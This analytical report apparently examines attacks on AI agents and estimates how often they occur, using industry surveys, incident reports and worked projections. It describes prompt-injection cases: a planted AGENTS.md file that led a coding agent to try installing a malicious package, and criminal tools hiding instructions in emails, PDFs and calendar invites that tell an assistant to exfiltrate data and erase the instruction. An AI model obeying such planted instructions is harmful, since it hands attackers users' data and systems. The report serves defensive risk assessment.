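LiteLLM lets an administrator test a connection to a new tool before saving it. Attackers submitted a fake tool whose settings contained a command, which LiteLLM ran without checking. The command installed cryptocurrency-mining software, then sent back a normal reply so that the test appeared to succeed. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws in June. Wiz also cites other researchers who linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that combine this flaw with another.

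A real company would have lost the computing power used for mining, and possibly every key stored on the LiteLLM gateway, which can hold keys for each AI provider the company uses. LiteLLM's master key wasn't in any file, but some attackers knew the program well enough to extract it from memory. Others hid their mining software in a folder named after a popular coding agent, where an administrator might overlook it.

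AI was largely incidental to these attacks, since criminals can mine cryptocurrency on any server. Like firewalls, these systems are easy to find by scanning the Internet, and there are many of them. Wiz reports that 90% of cloud environments run some AI software of their own. Attackers can therefore reach many AI systems with methods they already use, and have had to learn only a few details about each product.

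Wiz also reports a more unusual attack on its decoy agent frameworks. The attackers apparently sent prompts telling an agent to contact a server they controlled, which would show that the agent had run the command. In successful sessions, they then installed cryptocurrency mining software. If Wiz is right, criminals have already tried to make money by manipulating a model, and may have succeeded.

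Wiz inferred what the prompts probably said from the commands that ran on its machines. It did not capture the prompts themselves, so an ordinary flaw in the frameworks might also explain what happened. Even if Wiz is right, the attackers sent their instructions straight to an exposed agent, which is closer to direct than indirect prompt injection.

In other cases, attackers use a hijacked AI system as a tool. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attempts on the company's decoys, including attempts to exploit a serious LiteLLM flaw within five days of its disclosure. Some attackers used exposed AI servers, without the owners' knowledge, to run agents that attacked other organisations.

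Attackers have also reached AI users through poisoned software. TeamPCP's corrupted LiteLLM package stole cloud keys and access tokens, but AI was incidental to that attack too. The malicious OpenClaw add-ons come closer to an attack on agents because they relied on people who wanted to extend an agent, though the attackers still didn't have to manipulate a model.

### Instructions planted for a coding agent

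An incident from October 2026 depended on a model following an attacker's instructions. Coding agents look in the folder where they start for an instruction file, which developers use to explain how a project works. In Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet report finding a malicious file of this kind in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file contained instructions for the agent to install a software package already known to be malicious.

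The attack caused no reported loss. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that Forever Security stopped the agent before any of the malicious code ran and could not determine how the file had reached the computer. Forever Security's researchers showed that a website can save such a file without a click from the user, but this does not show that the attacker used that route.

The attacker targeted the agent and used it as the way in. The file looked like normal engineering guidelines and presented the malicious package as something the agent needed to install before starting its task. The agent tried to install it. This is the best evidence so far that someone has used indirect prompt injection against a working agent at a real company, and that the agent began to comply.

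The AGENTS.md attack is still a single case, reported by Forever Security, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) describes the company's article as partly advertising and notes that nobody has independently checked its figures. Those figures suggest that the attack could work elsewhere. VPNLab's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of Forever Security's customers start coding agents in the Downloads folder, and that OpenAI's Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of Forever Security's own tests.

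That is far above the 1.6% that Khodayari and colleagues measured. The difference makes sense because developers expect a coding agent to follow its instruction file, whereas a model summarising a web page is not supposed to follow instructions on the page. Attackers who can place text where an agent treats it as instructions may need much less skill with wording.

Check Point Research finds that some attackers already plant configuration files in AI tools to bypass the safeguards of commercial models, which they want to use in their own attacks. The same knowledge would help them write a file that targets someone else's agent.

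Developers faced a more conventional threat in the same month. Trent (2026), in *The Downloads Folder as an Agent Kill Chain*, reports that a fake extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, appeared briefly in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor and gave attackers a backdoor into developers' computers. Claude Code's popularity made the extension good bait, but an attacker could do the same with an extension for any widely used program.

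### What researchers have demonstrated

Researchers have shown that much more is possible. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four teams that broke into AI agents, each in a different way, within about ten days in July. One team, from Manifold Security, found that a malicious browser extension could fake a user's click and make Anthropic's browser agent read the user's email, documents and calendar. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that in September AIR Security disclosed a flaw in four major coding agents. The agents failed to check that the plugin code they downloaded matched the version someone had reviewed.

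Companies can use these demonstrations to learn what to fix, but the demonstrations are weak evidence of what criminals are doing. A researcher has to succeed only once and doesn't need to find victims or collect money. Publishing a flaw can also prompt the developer to fix it before criminals build attacks that use it. Criminals may still adopt some of these methods later, as they did with SQL injection.

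### Criminal tools for attacking agents

By the summer of 2026, criminals had begun to sell tools for indirect prompt injection. In July, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described advertisements for these tools on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. The tools produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that contain hidden instructions for AI systems. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) brought the subject more attention in August, but it repeats Proofpoint's findings without adding separate evidence.

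Calendar invitations might appeal to criminals because they require less of the victim than ordinary phishing, which works only if a person opens the message and acts on it. An invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before anyone accepts it, and an assistant that summarises the day's meetings may then read the hidden text. In one example, that text tells the assistant to upload data to a location the attacker controls and then delete the instruction. As with Zscaler's scam page, a criminal could also add hidden text to a phishing email that already targets people, at almost no extra cost.

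It is unclear how well the tools work. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and doubts that an agent would process the hidden text in one of the PDF files as its author intended. Rapid7 finds little independent verification of the capabilities of GhostGPT, another advertised criminal AI tool. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, and buyers who are cheated cannot easily report it to the police.

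Given the history of exploit kits, a cheap rental service is a warning sign. These tools cost roughly an eighth as much per week as a typical kit on RuMarket. But kit sellers kept the attacks working and sometimes supplied the victims, while these tools, as advertised, only produce the bait. The buyer still has to find agents with useful access and a way to turn that access into money. If each one brought in $3, as on Zscaler's page, the buyer would need 50 successful attacks a month to pay for the subscription.

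As of July, Proofpoint's researchers had not yet seen criminals use hidden instructions in email regularly or on a large scale. They suspect that criminals have not turned to attacking AI systems in large numbers because attacks on people still work so well. They expect this to change as companies adopt more AI applications that are worth attacking.

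## How often are AI agents attacked, and how can the rate be estimated?

An organisation deciding how much to spend on protecting its agents needs to know how likely they are to be attacked. Attack counts don't show this likelihood. For example, GreyNoise's decoys recorded 91,403 attack sessions, but nobody knows how many real servers received the same traffic.

A *base rate* is how often an event occurs in a defined population over a defined period. The numerator is the number of events, and the denominator is the number of pages, prompts, agents or organisations where they could have happened. If a security company announces 500 attacks on its customers' agents, the risk to each agent depends on how many agents there are and how long a period the count covers. The same count could mean one attack for every two agents in a week, if there are 1,000 agents, or one for every 20,000 agents in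 a year, if there are ten million.

### One set of attacks, many rates

The event being counted also needs a definition. It could be an attempt, an agent following the attacker's instructions, a breach or a financial loss, and each of these is usually rarer than the one before.

Suppose 100 companies run 1,000 agents, which together read 365 million documents in a year, and that attackers plant hidden instructions in 400 of those documents. All the numbers in this table are invented.

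| Event | Number | Per million documents | Share of agents affected | Share of companies affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 400 | 1.1 | 4% | 5% |
| Agent follows the instructions | 8 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 3% |
| Breach | 3 | 0.008 | 0.3% | 2% |
| Financial loss | 1 | 0.003 | 0.1% | 1% |

For the same year, a security company could truthfully report either that attackers tampered with one document in 900,000 or that they targeted one company in 20. The second figure sounds far more alarming.

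Rates measured in real data vary just as much. In the Common Crawl web archive, Khodayari and colleagues found about 10 injected instructions per million pages, but only 8.1 affected pages per million, because some pages contain several instructions. For hosts (roughly, websites), the rate was 11.5 affected per million hosts. Adding results from two search engines for Internet-connected devices raised the number of affected pages by 21% and the number of affected hosts sevenfold. In the combined data, one instruction template appears on 1,018 hosts, usually on a single page of each, while another appears on 548 pages of one host.

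Khodayari and colleagues suggest counting hosts when a site's operator wrote the instructions, since one decision can change thousands of pages. Counting pages is more useful when many people post on one site, such as a job board. The theft of Drift's tokens raises the same problem of what to count, because one break-in potentially affected more than 700 organisations.

In May 2026, Check Point's detector flagged nearly 1% of the prompts it observed as malicious, more than a thousand times the share of web pages with an injected instruction. The two figures don't contradict each other, because one covers prompts and the other web pages, and they come from different detectors.

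### A yearly estimate for one agent

An agent that reads 1,000 random web pages a day reads 365,000 a year. At the rate of 8.1 affected pages per million in the web data, it would encounter roughly three affected pages a year.

In Khodayari and colleagues' tests, small models that read plain text followed 8% of the instructions. At that rate, the agent would follow about 0.24 instructions a year, or about one every four years. This estimate changes greatly with the assumptions.

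| Instructions counted | Chance that the agent follows one | Encounters a year | Average time between instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8% | 2.9 | 4 years |
| All | 1.6%, the average of all trials | 2.9 | 22 years |
| Those that try to run a command or steal data | 8% | 0.046 | 270 years |
| Those that try to steal data | 8% | 0.003 | 4,100 years |
| Commands and data theft, if ten times as common as observed | 50% | 0.46 | 4 years |

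Only 141 pages contained instructions for an AI system to run a command and 10 contained instructions to steal data, so the estimate falls sharply once we exclude the requests for nonsense. Both counts include some pages from outside the crawl, which makes these estimates slightly too high. The last row assumes that the keyword search missed nine out of ten serious instructions and that attackers succeed as often as those who adapted their text in the experiments cited by Chhabra and colleagues. Those two assumptions bring the estimate back to one every four years.

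How often an agent encounters injections also depends on which sites it visits. Khodayari and colleagues found much higher rates of injection on sites ranked below 100,000 in popularity than on the 10,000 most popular sites. Job listings, shopping, web hosting and phone services had high rates even among some of the more popular sites. An agent that compares prices at small shops will therefore encounter more injected instructions than one that reads the news.

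Encounters also come in clusters, so most agents would meet no affected pages in a year and a few would meet many. If the agent reads ten pages on each site it visits, it visits 36,500 sites a year and can expect 0.42 of them to be affected, which gives it about a one in three chance of visiting at least one affected site. If the affected pages were scattered evenly, it would have a 95% chance of meeting at least one.

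About half of the instructions are in the *headers* that a server sends before the page itself. An agent that receives only the page's text would therefore encounter roughly half as many instructions. The test results may already reflect this, because Khodayari and colleagues sampled from all the instructions they had found, and the sample probably included some in headers.

The estimate leaves out emails, calendar invitations and files, which an attacker can send to a chosen victim. If one email in 100,000 contained a hidden instruction (an invented rate), an agent that read 200 emails a day would read 0.73 such emails a year. That is 16 times the estimate for commands and data theft on the web, even though the agent would read only a fifth as many documents.

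A low rate per agent can still mean many incidents in total. If each agent followed one malicious instruction every 270 years, a million agents would follow about 3,700 a year. That total matters to the author of a malicious page, but a company with three agents is concerned with its own small share.

### What IBM's surveys measure

Surveys of organisations come closer to measuring actual harm. IBM (2025) reported that 13% of organisations had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and IBM (2026) put the share at more than 20%.

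These are not yearly risks for organisations in general, because every organisation in both surveys had suffered a data breach. The first survey covered 600 organisations with breaches between March 2024 and February 2025, and the second covered 602 with breaches in the following 12 months. To estimate the risk for an ordinary organisation, we have to multiply by the chance that it suffers a breach at all:

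P(AI breach in a year) = P(any breach in a year) × P(AI breach, given a breach)

IBM's surveys supply only the last term. The next table uses three invented values for the chance of any breach.

| Illustrative chance of any breach in a year | Chance of an AI breach, using 13% | Chance of an AI breach, using 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.26% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 2% |
| 30% | 3.9% | 6% |

If one organisation in ten suffers a breach each year, about one in 50 suffers an AI breach, far fewer than the one in five among IBM's breached organisations. This estimate assumes that IBM's sample is typical of organisations that suffer breaches. Organisations that already know about a breach may also look harder for signs that it affected their AI systems.

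The category is broader than agents, since an "AI model or application" could be a chatbot that cannot take actions. The results also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2025 survey, 20% of organisations reported a breach due to "shadow AI", meaning AI that employees use without permission. Attackers used AI tools in 16% of breaches in that survey, and in about a quarter of malicious breaches in 2026. Any of these figures could be quoted as the share of breaches that involve AI, although they measure different things.

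Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic*, reports an average cost of $5.33 million for incidents that involved AI, $4.70 million for those that didn't, and $4.99 million for all breaches. If the two groups make up the whole sample, about 46% of the breaches involved AI. The cost comparison therefore seems to use a much broader definition of AI involvement than the 20% figure, so we shouldn't combine the two to estimate expected losses.

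### How attackers got into AI systems

IBM reported that the most common causes of AI breaches in 2026 were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations (27%). An *API* is the interface through which one program sends requests to another. Together, these causes account for 54% of AI breaches if each organisation named only one cause, but the share could be as low as 27% if organisations could name several, because the two groups may overlap.

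Either way, the leading causes are weaknesses that companies also have in systems without AI. This supports a limited form of the weakest-link argument. Attackers who reach an AI system often seem to get in through the ordinary software around it. But the survey can't show whether they chose the AI system because it was the easiest target or found it after getting in through a badly configured cloud account.

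IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports similar incident rates for open-source models and models from outside vendors, which suggests that the choice of model matters less than how a company connects and protects it.

The same analysis finds that 92% of the organisations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls for AI. That figure shows little on its own, because only 40% of all surveyed organisations used access controls on their AI models and data. Combining these figures gives an AI breach rate of about 31% among organisations without controls and 4% among those with them.

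That is nearly an eightfold difference, but it probably overstates the benefit of controls. "Proper" controls may be a stricter standard than having some controls, and a company that has just been breached is more likely to call its controls inadequate. Companies with good controls may also have better security in general.

IBM puts the average loss from prompt injection at $5.89 million, slightly less than the $6.07 million for *model inversion*, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers. This is rare evidence that organisations have lost money to manipulated models. However, about 120 organisations reported any AI breach, so the average for prompt injection may be based on only a few cases. That average also covers both direct and indirect injection, and a high cost per incident doesn't show that such incidents are common.

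### When counts rise and risk does not

The rise from 13% to 20% is too large to be due to chance. With about 600 organisations in each survey, sampling error would rarely produce a difference of more than about four percentage points. But more organisations also had AI systems to attack, which could explain part of the rise.

Suppose that 50% of the organisations in IBM's first survey used AI, and 80% of those in the second did (both numbers are invented). The share of AI users with an AI breach would then have fallen slightly, from 26% to 25%, while the share of all organisations with an AI breach rose by about half.

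Something like this may have happened, judging by McKinsey's figures. Among respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, the share whose organisation was scaling agents rose from 27% to 40%, an increase of 48%. IBM's share rose by about 54%. If agents spread equally fast among the organisations IBM surveyed, the risk to each organisation with agents rose by only about 4%. This is only a rough check, because the two surveys cover different periods and IBM's also counts AI systems that aren't agents.

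As people adopt more AI systems, the risk to each system falls more for some attacks than for others. If 100 criminals can each break into ten systems a year, doubling the number of systems halves the risk to each one, unless more criminals join them. But a hidden instruction on a public web page can affect every agent that reads it. If the number of agents doubles and the pages stay the same, each agent faces the same risk as before and the total number of incidents doubles.

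### When a company has seen no attacks

Many companies will have no recorded attacks on their agents. That doesn't prove that the risk is zero, but it does set a limit on it. If each of n agents has the same independent chance p of an attack during the year, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record:

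(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical *rule of three*, a company that runs 50 agents for a year without an attack can be 95% confident that the yearly rate is below about 6% per agent. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, it would need 3,000 agents to go a year without an attack. Few companies have that many agents, so most would have to pool their records.

The rule covers only attacks that the company would notice. If it would notice only one in five, the upper limit rises from 6% to about 30%. If the company has observed one attack, the upper limit is about 4.7/n instead of 3/n.

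The agents also have to be reasonably independent. If all 50 depend on one supplier's connector, a theft from that supplier could expose them all at once. For that risk, a year without an incident is closer to one trial than to 50, and it rules out only a yearly rate above 95%.

Companies can also apply the rule to tests. If an agent resists 1,000 different hidden instructions, its failure rate on instructions like those is probably below 0.3%. This limit does not apply to an attacker who keeps rewriting the text until something works.

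### Attacks that nobody counts

The number of reported attacks is roughly the true number multiplied by the share that are detected and the share of those that are reported. If detection improves from 10% to 20% and nothing else changes, the reported number doubles even though there are still 1,000 attacks a year.

In IBM's 2025 survey, 13% of organisations reported an AI breach and another 8% didn't know whether they had suffered one. If all of that 8% had, the true figure would have been 21%, about the same as the following year's. Better detection could therefore explain the whole increase, although it is unlikely that every uncertain organisation had been breached.

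Agents make attacks harder to detect. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies note that an agent's logs can be long and repetitive, and that its tools may operate outside the company's monitoring. An attacker could also use one of those tools to send data out unnoticed. The agencies also say that knowledge of threats to agents is still developing. Industry reports focus on misuse of AI platforms, so some attacks unique to agents may go unrecorded.

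Other errors inflate counts, such as false alarms and cases counted more than once because several companies report them. Companies that sell protection also have little reason to publish figures for months with few attacks.

When two teams search for attacks independently, the overlap in what they find can be used to estimate how many both missed. Suppose one team finds 40 attacks and another finds 30, ten of which the first team also found. The first team seems to catch about a third of all attacks, so there are probably about 120 in total, and both teams missed about 60. This wouldn't work well for the two large web studies because they aren't independent. They would tend to find and miss the same instructions, which would make the estimated total too low.

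### Exploited flaws, insurance claims and incident databases

CISA's list of exploited flaws is a stricter source than most vendors' counts, because CISA requires evidence that attackers have used each flaw. Several entries from 2026 concern AI products. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway Vulnerabilities* reports that CISA added one flaw in the LiteLLM gateway and one in an ordinary network security product. In August, CISA added a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building agents, that could let attackers run code without logging in. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the same batch included two flaws in conventional software.

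Of the six products with flaws that CISA added to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog on 2 September, between one and four are AI infrastructure, depending on the definition. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports seven flaws in these products and lists LiteLLM, Kestra and Starlette first. Callahan's *Three-of-Seven CISA KEV Additions Now Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) counts LiteLLM, Starlette and JFrog Artifactory as AI infrastructure. Of these four products, only LiteLLM exists specifically to serve AI models. Kestra runs automated workflows, Starlette is a framework for web services and Artifactory stores software packages.

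These three batches contain 12 flaws, at least three of them in LiteLLM or Langflow. Using that quarter to estimate AI's share of the whole list would be misleading, because we are looking only at batches that included an AI product. VulnCheck's figure of about 6% for the first half of 2026 is a better estimate because it covers every newly exploited flaw the company recorded.

Even a complete list of exploited flaws would not show how many victims there were, because each flaw appears once whether attackers used it against one company or 10,000. To estimate the risk per installation, we would need the number of installations and the number of break-ins. The list will also miss most cases in which an agent works as designed and follows a stranger's instructions, because it covers flaws in particular products that owners can fix or remove.

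Insurance claims could provide a better estimate of the rate because an insurer knows how many policies it has sold, how long each one lasts and how much it has paid out. If 10,000 insured companies made 20 claims for manipulated agents in a year, the annual claim rate would be 0.2%. Claims would not include losses no larger than the *deductible* (the part of a loss that the customer pays), and a claim for a fraudulent payment might not record that an agent made the payment.

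Incident databases are good for finding examples, but they rarely include the denominator needed to estimate a rate. They can also include unconfirmed losses, as the OECD's entry on the payment scams did. They would be more useful if each entry recorded separately whether an agent read the attacker's instructions, whether it followed them and whether it caused a loss.

### What officials and security companies expect

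Government agencies expect attacks on agents but don't estimate how many there will be, so there is no forecast to compare with later events. In joint guidance that CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, the five countries' agencies warn that agents bring together prompts, company data and secret keys, which makes them "an attractive target for malicious actors". The guidance recommends introducing agents gradually and assuming that they may behave unexpectedly until security standards mature, which is sensible when the attack rate is unknown.

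David C's warning of a wave of breaches applies only if developers don't design their applications with prompt injection in mind. He notes that SQL injection is now rare in websites, after a decade of breaches led to safer defaults.

Security companies are more confident that attacks will increase. Google expects indirect prompt injection to grow in scale and sophistication in the near future. Forcepoint's researchers believe time to prepare is running out, according to Help Net Security. IBM had already called AI "an easy, high value target" in 2025. These companies see more attacks than outsiders do, but they also sell security products.

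Nearly all of these statements are consistent with growth of either 10% or 1,000% a year. They are useful evidence that informed people expect an increase, but a company can't calculate a budget from them.

### Why Google's growth rate is a poor forecast

The only published growth rate for malicious instructions on the web is Google's 32% rise in three months. If that rate continued, the number would grow 3-fold in one year, 28-fold in three and nearly 260-fold in five.

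Google compared only a few months, and without its counts we can't tell whether the rise is larger than random variation. Even if the counts are large, one operator could cause a jump by adding an instruction to every page of a big site.

Khodayari and colleagues' data point to slower growth over a longer period. Of the 9,676 affected pages in the October 2025 crawl, at least 5,672 already had an instruction a year earlier. The number of affected pages therefore grew by at most about 71% that year, and by less if some sites had removed their instructions in the meantime. Google's rate would mean about 200% a year. The comparison isn't exact, because Google's rate covers only malicious instructions and a later period.

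Early growth also tends to slow. The number of attackers can easily rise from 10 to 20, but a limited number of criminals can switch to attacking agents, and they have to share the profitable targets. Successful attacks also lead companies to restrict their agents, as they eventually did with databases.

### Three projections

A projection can start with 1,000 organisations in the year to February 2026, IBM's latest survey period. If 10% of them suffer a breach and 20% of those have an AI breach, there are 20 AI breaches. We assume that two of these involve a manipulated model and 18 involve conventional methods such as stolen keys. The 20% is IBM's figure, but the 10% and the split between methods are guesses.

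The table projects these numbers three years ahead, to the year ending February 2029. Each multiplier is relative to the starting year.

| Assumption or result | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems per organisation | 1.5 times | 2 times | 3 times |
| Conventional attacks per AI system | 0.8 times | 1.25 times | 1.5 times |
| Chance that a conventional attack succeeds | 0.75 times | 0.8 times | Unchanged |
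| Attempts at manipulation per AI system | 0.8 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| Chance that manipulation succeeds | 0.5 times | 0.75 times | Unchanged |
| AI breaches by conventional methods (now 18) | 16 | 36 | 81 |
| AI breaches by manipulation (now 2) | 1 | 6 | 24 |
| All AI breaches per 1,000 organisations (now 20) | 17 | 42 | 105 |

In the low case, attackers still find enough unpatched servers to target, companies restrict what their agents can do, and model providers block common tricks. AI breaches fall slightly even though the number of AI systems grows.

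The middle case assumes the number of AI systems doubles in three years, in line with what security buyers told McKinsey about agents. Breaches also roughly double, but the risk to each system rises by only 5% because better defences nearly cancel out the extra attacks.

In the high case, the injection tools Underhill describes become reliable and defences do not improve. Breaches rise fivefold, but conventional methods still cause more than three-quarters of them. Manipulation would overtake conventional methods only if it grew much faster than this, or if it already causes far more than a tenth of AI breaches.

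If breaches by manipulation instead grew at Google's rate of 32% a quarter, they would reach 56 per 1,000 organisations after three years, more than twice as many as in the high case. After six years, they would reach about 1,570 per 1,000, or more than one for every organisation.

IBM's future surveys could help show which case is closest. If 80 in every 1,000 organisations still have only conventional breaches, the share of breached organisations that report an AI breach would be about 18% in the low case, 34% in the middle case and 57% in the high case. Extending the rise from 13% to 20% in a straight line would give 41%, somewhat above the middle case, so the middle case looks like the best guess for now. The low case becomes more likely if much of the recent rise came from better detection.
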